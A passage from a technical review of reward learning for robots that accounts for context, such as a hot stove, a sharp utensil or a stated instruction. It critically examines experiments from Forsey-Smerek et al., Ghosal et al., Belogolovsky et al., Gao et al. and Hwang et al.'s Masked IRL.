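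The first stage learns from comparisons, which show the order of two values more readily than the size of the gap between them. The gap matters once the reward adds several features together. Suppose three states have true stove values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the network learns 0, 0.9 and 1, which puts every pair in the right order. The robot can either raise the stove value from the lowest to the middle level or raise a cup feature by 0.7, and the person weighs the two features equally. Raising the cup feature is better, by 0.7 to 0.5, but with the learned values the robot would choose the stove, by 0.9 to 0.7. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that some features, such as distance from a person, kept a noticeable error for this reason.

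Other researchers had already asked people about features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined comparisons with questions about which features were important, and people reported a better experience training the robot. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which example they preferred and also which features they preferred. Their method found accurate rewards with fewer comparisons than one that used only judgements of whole examples. Both kinds of question are about the person's preferences, whereas a contextual feature query is meant to exclude them.

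### Three simulated tabletops

The main experiments used simulated people and a robot arm over a table. Each of the three environments had three features and two context readings:

| Environment | Features | Context readings |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Height above the table, distance from the stove, distance from the laptop | Weight of the block, heat of the stove |
| Cup | Angle of the cup, distance from the stove, distance from the laptop | Fullness of the cup, heat of the stove |
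| Utensil | Pointing at the person, distance from the person, distance from the stove | Sharpness of the utensil, heat of the stove |

A simulated person's weight on each feature was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 125 different people. The researchers held out ten for testing. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen states, and averaged the results over six runs.

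The baselines were a network trained on one simulated person and shared networks with 10, 25 or 50 reward heads, each head trained on a different person. For a new person, the baselines kept the shared network and fitted a new head.

In the first experiment, context affected only one feature, and each method received 100 pre-training queries. The new method used all 100 on that feature. In the second experiment, context affected all three features, and each method received 300 pre-training queries, which gave the new method 100 per feature. The table shows accuracy after 5 and 10 further preference queries about a new person's reward. From the first experiment, it includes only the cases with the largest and smallest leads at 5 queries. From the second, it includes all results.

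| Environment and features affected | New method, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | New method, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Utensil, pointing only | 80.2% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

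Forsey-Smerek and colleagues claim up to 15% better performance with 5 to 10 queries, and a later revision of their abstract repeats the figure. The 15% is a difference in percentage points, taken from the first row of the table. With five queries, the average lead was 11.7 points across the nine tests with one affected feature and 6.6 points across the three tests with all features affected.

They also report that the baselines needed ten times as many preference queries in the second stage to reach the same accuracy. If each task needs 10 of these queries instead of 100, the first task in the first experiment takes 110 answers in total instead of 200, and ten tasks take 200 instead of 1,100. The overall saving therefore approaches a factor of ten only when someone reuses the same calibrated features for many tasks.

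### Was the comparison fair?

The simulated people behaved exactly as the new method assumes. Their true rewards were weighted sums of three calibrated features, and they all shared the same calibrations. Each feature depended on a single context reading, so the combined effect of a full cup and a hot stove was never worse than the sum of their separate effects. The method allows several readings to affect one feature, so it could in principle learn a worse combined effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

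They also made few mistakes. They picked the better of two states 88% of the time when the states differed by 0.1 on a feature that runs from 0 to 1, and 98% of the time when the difference was 0.2. Real people may find it hard to judge such small differences, particularly between a state with a hot stove and one with a cool stove.

The new method had another advantage in the first experiment because the researchers gave it the feature that the context affected, while the baselines had to learn which feature it was from preferences over whole states. To address this, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues designed the second experiment so that the new method could no longer concentrate its queries on one feature. It still led, but by less, so the second experiment is the better guide to how useful the method is.

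The baselines had very little data for each head. In the first experiment, dividing 100 queries among 50 heads left two answers for each head's seven weights. The 25-head network had four answers per head, and the 10-head network had ten. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the larger baselines from learning a useful representation. They chose 100 queries because the calibrated features had mostly stopped improving by that point, and observed that networks with more heads needed more queries. This number of queries therefore suited the new method better. The second experiment used three times as many, which helped the multi-head networks, but the 50-head version still had only six answers per head.

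This is still a reasonable test for a designer who can collect only a few hundred answers. It does not show what happens with much more prior data, such as the thousands of answers per rater that Barreto and colleagues used. With enough data, a shared network might separate heat from personal priorities without the designer's help.

In other respects, the researchers helped the baselines. They let each new head be a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, tried both freezing and fine-tuning the shared network, and compared their method with whichever version did best. But they tuned only the 50-head version of the multi-head design, reasoning that it was trained on the most varied rewards, and applied the same settings to the others. The 10-head version, often the strongest baseline, might have done better if tuned separately. They also chose settings for the final reward based on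 results from ten test rewards, so the reported accuracies may be somewhat too high.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues included no meta-IRL method among their baselines, although they criticise those methods for needing too much data. They cite a comparison by Mandi and colleagues, which found fine-tuning at least as good as meta-learning. That only partly supports their choice of baselines, because an agent could recognise the tasks in that comparison on sight, whereas a new person's weights are hidden. MandRIL or PEMIRL might have done better or worse than the shared networks. Both learn from demonstrations, so they would first need some adaptation.

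The new method also differs from the baselines in both its model, which separates saliency from priorities, and the kind of query it learns from. The results don't show how much each difference contributes. Researchers could test this by training the same calibrated features on ordinary preference queries, or by training a shared network on contextual feature queries before fitting its heads.

The accuracy figures also don't measure how the network handles a stove that is off. The researchers drew the simulated heat values at random between 0 and 1, so a heat of exactly zero had no realistic chance of appearing in the training or test data. Under the true stove feature, a robot directly over the stove scores 1 when the stove is off and 0 at the slightest heat, but the network had no examples from which to learn this jump. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues plotted the learned features, they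 found that distance from the stove still mattered when it was off, and they saw the same problem with an empty cup. They attribute the problem to random sampling, which can miss small but important regions.

One suggested remedy is to collect more data within a single important context using feature traces. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced these for teaching a robot features it lacks entirely. A trace is a recorded sequence of states along which the feature falls from its highest value to its lowest, so every earlier state should score at least as high as every later one. The learner also treats the starting points of different traces as equal to each other, and likewise their end points. A single trace with 20 states provides 190 ordered pairs, which would take a person 190 answers to provide through separate queries.

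The robot could also choose its own questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used statistics of the demonstrations to infer which features people had not shown well enough. The robot then described in words the features it was unsure about and requested demonstrations of them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this method recovered rewards significantly better than random questions or passively collected data. A robot with calibrated features could ask about a stove that is off in a similar way, but it would first have to recognise that this context needs separate attention.

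### Twelve people teach their own preferences

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then tested whether people can answer contextual feature queries. Twelve participants, aged 22 to 65, taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They practised on 50 queries, then answered 100 for each feature. The researchers expected 100 queries to take 8 to 10 minutes.

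Each participant then inspected four unlabelled models of each feature: the original uncalibrated model and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated how well each model matched their preference, from 4 to 28, and ranked the four from best (1) to worst (4).

| Answers used in training | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
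| Average rank | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 1.79 |

All three calibrated versions received significantly higher ratings than the original, and the version calibrated with 50 answers did significantly better than the one with 25. Going from 50 to 100 made little difference. For the stove, 25 answers seem to have been too few, because participants ranked that version no higher on average than the uncalibrated distance.

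The heat and sharpness settings came from short lists of fixed values that included zero, so the stove was off in about one state in eight. The researchers didn't see the failures that had appeared with continuous values, which supports their explanation that the random sampling caused those failures.

The study is good evidence that people can teach a robot how context affects a feature and recognise the result. But the researchers told participants which context to think about, and the participants didn't teach a complete reward or try any of the baselines. The study therefore doesn't test the claim that the method needs fewer queries, or the assumption that a person's priorities stay fixed while saliency changes.

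Participants also wrote down how they wanted the robot to behave, which allows a rough check on whether people share saliencies. For the stove, seven of the 12 gave the general rule that the robot should keep further away when it was hotter. Among the others, one wanted the robot to stay at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on, and another made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula. For sharp utensils, six gave the same general rule and six described five different variations on it. One wanted a personal zone that no utensil should enter, and wanted it to be larger for sharper utensils.

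These answers are evidence against sharing one set of saliencies across everyone, and so against the reduction from 600 weights to 90 in the example with 20 people. Even people who gave the same general rule might disagree about the temperature at which a stove becomes a concern. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that a robot could start from common preferences but would still have to adapt to each person. At the pace they expected, someone could teach three features from scratch in about half an hour. That is reasonable for a household robot that will do many tasks for the same person, but less so for a robot that serves each customer once.

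### Switching features on and off

A simpler form of the idea restricts saliency to two values, so that a feature either matters in a context or doesn't. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) applied this form to prediction and imitation, not to learning rewards, in *Contextual Reliability*. Their example is a self-driving car that detects a car braking in the next lane. On most roads this is a poor reason to stop, because the other driver may be about to turn. At a pedestrian crossing, it may mean that someone hidden from view is stepping into the road. A model that always ignores the neighbouring car, or always copies it, is therefore dangerous in some contexts.

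Their method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), also has two stages. People first mark which features matter in a small part of the training data, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. A second model then makes the actual prediction. During training and use, ENP replaces the features marked as irrelevant with noise or zeros, so the second model can't rely on them.

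Ghosal and colleagues give a reason a single network may struggle to learn this structure by itself. To use the neighbouring car's speed correctly, the network has to distinguish contexts where that speed matters from those where it doesn't. Without labels, the only evidence that the two contexts differ is that the speed is useful in one and misleading in the other, and the network can detect this only once it has learned how to use the speed. Marking the relevant features removes this circular dependence. The same argument supports asking about saliency directly in reward learning.

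They also compared ENP with training a separate model for each context. In a simplified linear setting with two contexts, separate models have a larger error bound on the rarer context, by a factor that grows as $1/\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is that context's share of the data. If 1% of the data come from the rarer context, the factor is about 10. Separate models can't reuse what the common context reveals about features that matter in both. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues raise the same objection to treating each context as a new task.

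Ghosal and colleagues ran three experiments:

- In a bird classification task, they blurred and cropped 5% of the bird images. The background (land or water) helps to identify a blurred bird but can mislead when the bird is clear. On the worst group of images, ENP was 72.8% accurate, compared with 67% for ordinary training.
- In a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, they added noise to the speed reading in some places. There, the previous action helps to show which way the car is heading, but elsewhere it is a misleading cue for a policy that imitates an expert. ENP scored −139.5, compared with −170.4 for a policy that never saw the previous action and −194 for one that always did.
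- In recordings of real traffic, human annotators had marked which road users mattered to the driver. When the researchers deleted the irrelevant ones from the test scenes, ENP's average error in predicting a vehicle's path was 0.774, compared with 0.817 for ordinary training.

ENP needed feature marks on 10% of the training data in the first two experiments and on 20% of the annotated scenes in the third. In the bird experiment, a method that trains for the worst-performing group did equally well (73%) when it had context labels for every image, so ENP's explicit structure meant it needed fewer labels but did not improve accuracy. In the valley experiment, the same method scored only −188.3 even with all the context labels, so ENP had a clear advantage. The traffic result is the most realistic of the three but modest, at about 5%.

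In the example with 600 weights, this approach would replace the 30 saliencies with 30 yes-or-no answers. The scale problem would disappear for any feature that matters in at least one context, because its saliency there is exactly 1. People may also find it easier to mark the relevant features than to compare a lukewarm stove with a glowing one. But a yes-or-no answer can't make a robot keep further from a hot stove than from a warm one. The model that uses the remaining features would have to learn that difference from its own data.

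Mistakes are also more serious when a feature can only be on or off. In the traffic experiment, the first model correctly predicted whether a road user was relevant about 84.9% of the time. If it wrongly marks the braking car at a crossing as irrelevant, the second model loses the only sign of the hidden pedestrian. With graded saliency, a value that was somewhat too low would still give the second model part of that signal.

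## Building the reward from stated contexts, modules and language

A robot with calibrated features has to work out which readings make up the context, but someone can also provide that information. For example, a hospital record gives a patient's age, the law determines which side of the road to drive on, and a cook can tell the robot to stay away from the laptop. A learner that starts from such statements has less to learn from demonstrations, but its reward depends on the statements being correct and complete.

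### A matrix from contexts to weights

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, treat the context as a list of known numbers $c$ that stay the same throughout an episode. In their basic model, the reward is

$$R_c(s)=c^\top W\,\phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists $k$ features of the state and $c$ lists $d$ context readings. The learned matrix $W$ has one number for each pair of a reading and a feature, and that number sets how much the reading adds to the feature's weight. The designer no longer has to guess which products of readings and features the reward needs, such as heat times distance, because $W$ has an entry for each one.

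Suppose the weight on distance from the stove is twice the heat. The robot can take a short route 0.3 from the stove or a long one 0.8 from it, and the long route has an extra time penalty of 0.4.

| Heat | Weight on distance | Gain from the extra distance | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Short |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Long |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Long |

If the learner has worked out the weights at heats of 0 and 1, the matrix also determines the weight at 0.5, so the robot needs no demonstration with a warm stove. But if the cook's concern grows with the square of the heat, the true weight at 0.5 is 0.5, the extra distance is worth only 0.25, and the cook would take the short route. Demonstrations at the two extremes would never reveal this mistake. The designer could add the square of the heat as another reading, but would have to think of doing so first.

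To fit $W$, the learner finds the best policy under its current reward in each context and compares that policy's feature totals, $\mu_c^W$, with the expert's, $\mu_c^*$:

$$\text{Loss}(W)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\,c^\top W\,(\mu_c^{W}-\mu_c^{*})\,\big]$$

The loss is zero if the expert's behaviour is optimal under the learned reward in every context. Belogolovsky and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. After $T$ steps of a standard descent method, the remaining loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt{dk}/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}\big)$, and each step needs only one demonstration in one context. Doubling the number of readings therefore doubles the number of steps needed for the same bound.

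In a second descent method, the number of steps scales with the logarithm of $dk$ instead of $dk$ itself. With 7 readings and 1,000 features, that factor is about 9 instead of 7,000. However, the numbers in $W$ must be non-negative and add up to 1, which restricts the rewards $W$ can represent. Belogolovsky and colleagues also extended Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid algorithm, in which the expert demonstrates only after the agent has fallen short.

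These guarantees concern the learned reward, not the true one. Setting $W$ to all zeros gives zero loss, because every policy is then optimal. The basic descent method avoids this solution by rescaling $W$ to a fixed length after each step, but this doesn't resolve the other ambiguities of demonstrations.

In a driving simulator where the context set the car's priorities, such as speed for an ambulance and safety for a bus, all the methods eventually matched the expert's score on contexts held out from training. The ellipsoid algorithm has the best guarantee if the expert reveals exact feature totals, but it needed more demonstrations than the descent methods, which could reuse old ones. In a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the learned rewards generalized to new patients after relatively few demonstrations. A network that copied the clinicians'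 actions was almost perfect on the training patients but needed much more data to do well on new ones.

Belogolovsky and colleagues then used real hospital records of 14,591 courses of treatment. Seven readings, including age and weight, formed the context, and the learner predicted which of five dose ranges clinicians chose for drugs that raise blood pressure. The linear matrix was right 45.17% of the time, the copying network 73.12%, and a deep network used in place of the matrix 83.74%. The linear assumption, on which the guarantees depend, failed on the only real data.

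Belogolovsky and colleagues take the 83.74% as evidence that physicians adapt treatment to the patient's context. This evidence is weak because the copying network received the same context. A better test would remove the context from their own model. Judging by the layer sizes they list, the deep network also has about 350 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the copying network. Matching the clinicians' doses also doesn't show that those doses were the best.

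The context takes little effort to obtain here because the hospital had already recorded it. The learner also needs the dynamics, which Belogolovsky and colleagues estimated from the same records after sorting patients into five clusters. Including an irrelevant reading does limited harm, since enough data can bring its weights close to zero, but leaving out a relevant one is worse. If clinicians also considered a test result that the records omit, the learner would have to average over patients whom the clinicians treated differently.

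The matrix also adds up the effects of different readings, so it can't represent joint effects unless the designer adds a reading for each combination. Nishi and Shimosaka (2020), in *Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a multilinear reward, which is linear in each factor while the others stay fixed. They modelled driving on residential roads, where caution varies with the weather, time of day, road width and direction of traffic. Their reward can represent a narrow road in the rain needing more caution than the sum of the two separate effects. However, with four yes-or-no factors, a full multilinear form has 16 numbers per feature instead of five.

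Nishi and Shimosaka used 141 km of real driving data and report that their model predicted defensive driving even in unfamiliar situations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues object that such methods need explicit access to the context. This requirement is easy to meet for weather and road width, but harder for contexts that usually go unrecorded, such as whether a driver is late for work.

Some contexts determine only whether a rule applies. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* gives the example of a household robot that has to consider privacy when it enters a bathroom that may be occupied, but not when it enters the kitchen.

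### Network modules on a graph of contexts

A designer may also know how the context variables are related. *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Hsu and Lee, 2022) represents this knowledge as a graph and attaches a small network, or module, to each variable. Each module has a separate set of parameters for each value of its variable.

At a road junction, one variable is the traffic rule (drive on the left or on the right) and another is the driver's intention (go straight, turn left or turn right). To score a right turn in a country that drives on the left, the learner passes the state's features through the traffic-rule module with its "left" parameters, then through the intention module with its "turn right" parameters. The six contexts need only five sets of parameters, besides the parameters that all contexts share. Right turns in both kinds of country train the same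 "turn right" parameters.

The rest is maximum-entropy IRL with a context label on every step. Gao and colleagues cut a trajectory wherever its label changes, so the context can change partway through a task. Belogolovsky and colleagues' model instead fixes the context for the whole episode.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the saving with four variables that have 20, 30, 10 and 20 possible values. Treating every combination as a separate context would require 120,000 sets of parameters, while they calculate that their graph requires 1,250 (their formula gives 1,230). The formula treats the first three variables as alternatives that never combine with each other. Most of the saving therefore comes from the designer's claim about which variables act together, and a different graph could save much less.

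They compared shared modules with a single network and with a method that learns a nearly separate reward for each context. All the methods received the context labels. The value of sharing depended on how complicated the contexts were:

- In a small grid with four possible destinations, there was only one context variable and therefore little to share. Shared modules and separate rewards performed about equally well, and both beat the single network.
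- At simulated junctions, shared modules had a slight advantage over separate rewards. The single network learned to distinguish driving on the left from driving on the right, but it mixed up going straight and turning.
- In a taxi task with ten contexts, the advantage was clear. The taxi had to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four terminals, and both subtasks could reuse what the learner knew about driving to a terminal. With at least 64 trajectories, shared modules gave good rewards, while separate rewards improved more slowly.

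For the taxi, the designer also removed parts of the state that didn't matter in a given subtask, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to fetch them. This reduced the 500 states to 125 for fetching, 100 for delivering and 25 for driving to a terminal. When Gao and colleagues put the irrelevant parts back, the learner still found good rewards but took longer to train, so removing them mainly saved computing time.

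The largest experiment used the driving simulator CARLA, with overhead images of the car's surroundings. The table gives the average distance between the learned and demonstrated paths, so lower is better.

| Method | Full routes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.713 m | 2.248 m |
| Nearly separate reward for each context | 0.542 m | 0.434 m |
| Shared modules | 0.440 m | 0.234 m |

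At intersections, separating the contexts accounts for about 90% of the improvement from the first row to the last. Sharing modules accounts for the other 10%, although it nearly halved the remaining error. On full routes, sharing modules accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

The designer has to draw the graph, and someone has to label the context at every step. The method also requires known dynamics, and most of the experiments used small grids. Gao and colleagues didn't test a wrong or incomplete graph, but some consequences follow from the design. A graph with modules for cold and hot stoves has no module for a warm one. If the graph leaves out rain, each module has to average over wet and dry roads. If the designer wrongly removes the passenger's destination from the fetching subtask, the learner can't learn that a driver avoids long trips, however many demonstrations it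 gets.

### Features that people teach

A matrix can only weigh the features it receives. If the robot has no feature for distance from the stove, a user can teach it one with feature traces, which run from the feature's highest value to its lowest. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, every trace starts at 1 and ends at 0 by default. The user can specify other values, which helps if no path falls steadily from 1 to 0. This option could also help with context. Suppose the feature measures safety around the stove, and the user records one trace that ends over a hot stove and another that ends over a warm one. With the default values, training pushes both end points towards the same value. The user could instead specify that the second trace ends at 0.5, but would have to notice the problem and choose that value.

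Traces also require the user to know which feature is missing and to guide the robot through it. *SIRL* (2023) only requires the user to look at three trajectories and pick the two most alike. A network turns each trajectory into a short code, and training adjusts the network until the codes of the chosen pair are closer to each other than to the third code by a set margin. The network can also train beforehand on trajectories without human answers.

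These answers are meant to be independent of what the person prefers. Someone who wants the robot near the laptop and someone who wants it far away could pick the same two paths as similar because both paths pass close to the laptop. One set of answers can therefore help in learning many later rewards. Each answer also carries up to 1.58 bits of information because it picks one of three possible pairs, while a choice between two options carries at most one bit.

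Similarity questions are limited because they don't specify what to compare. If three paths differ in both their distance from a laptop and the angle of a mug, one user may group them by distance and another by angle. A property that nobody uses in these judgements may be unavailable to every later reward, as with a frozen shared network. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also point out that neither feature traces nor similarity questions model how context affects the features.

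### Instructions and relevance masks

People can describe what they want faster than they can record traces, and language models can turn these descriptions into structure for the reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention that a language model could write the base features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which parts of the state matter.

In one task, a robot arm delivers a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. The user provides demonstrations and an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The instruction states what this person wants, which would otherwise be a hidden context, and implies that other things don't matter. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a mask $m$ that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

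A single network computes the reward $r(s\mid\ell)$ for every instruction $\ell$. Training combines the usual maximum-entropy loss with a penalty, summed over the states in the demonstrations:

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state after adding random noise to its $j$-th number, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, but a small change in that position changes the reward by 0.3. This adds $0.3\lambda$ to the loss, so training tends to remove the reward's dependence on the position. If many demonstrations show that the position does matter, the network can still learn to use it despite the penalty. With hard masking, the network can't do this because the numbers marked irrelevant are set to zero.

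Hwang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, such as distance from the laptop. Excluding people who ignore all five leaves 242 possible preferences. The networks trained on 40 preferences, with up to 10 demonstrations each, and were then fine-tuned on 30 new preferences. To match the method's accuracy, a network that received the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and one with hard masking needed up to 33% more. Since the networks also trained on demonstrations of the new preferences, this test doesn't show how well an instruction works alone. The demonstration counts also exclude the text used to train GPT-4o, which had already learned what "laptop" refers to.

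With perfect masks, both kinds of masking beat the network without masks. With GPT-4o's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, but the penalty still helped. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's masks removed numbers that mattered, which the network can't recover under hard masking. The table also shows the masks' precision (the share of marked numbers that matter) and recall (the share of numbers that matter that the mask marks).

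| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, the masks included everything that mattered, and their only errors were including unnecessary numbers. This doesn't fit the explanation for why hard masking failed. However, these figures accompany an experiment with six simple preferences, each about a single object, and GPT-4o may have made worse mistakes with more complicated ones.

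That experiment used instructions such as "Stay away", which leaves out the object, or "Table", which leaves out what to do about it. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrator curved around the laptop, "Stay away" probably referred to the laptop. The idea comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which, according to Hwang and colleagues, showed that comparing demonstrations with a robot's normal behaviour helps to recover what people intend.

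GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. In the other cases, the learner would receive a clear but wrong instruction, which may be worse than a vague one. Clarification improved the precision of the masks but not their recall, although Hwang and colleagues state that all the measures improved. On new preferences, masking with clarified instructions gave 21.4% higher accuracy than the unmasked network with ambiguous ones. This comparison changes both the masking and the instructions, and the clarified instructions came from the most accurate of five rounds, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

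Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real arm, which two experts guided by hand. The team then used the learned rewards to choose among recorded trajectories for new preferences, without further training. GPT-4o's masks reduced the loss of true reward by 44.8% relative to the unmasked network, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. Errors in GPT-4o's masks therefore left the loss about 36% higher than it was with perfect masks. The experts demonstrated preferences they had been assigned, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles the instructions people give about their own wishes.

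A mask can only select from the numbers in the robot's state, so a robot with no heat reading can't correctly follow "Keep away from the stove when it's hot", however well the language model understands the sentence. Even with a heat reading, the mask doesn't specify how far away to stay at each temperature, a limit it shares with Ghosal and colleagues' yes-or-no feature marks. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting people correct the masks and estimating how uncertain each mask is. A robot could then ask whether the angle of the cup matters before training on a mask that leaves it out.
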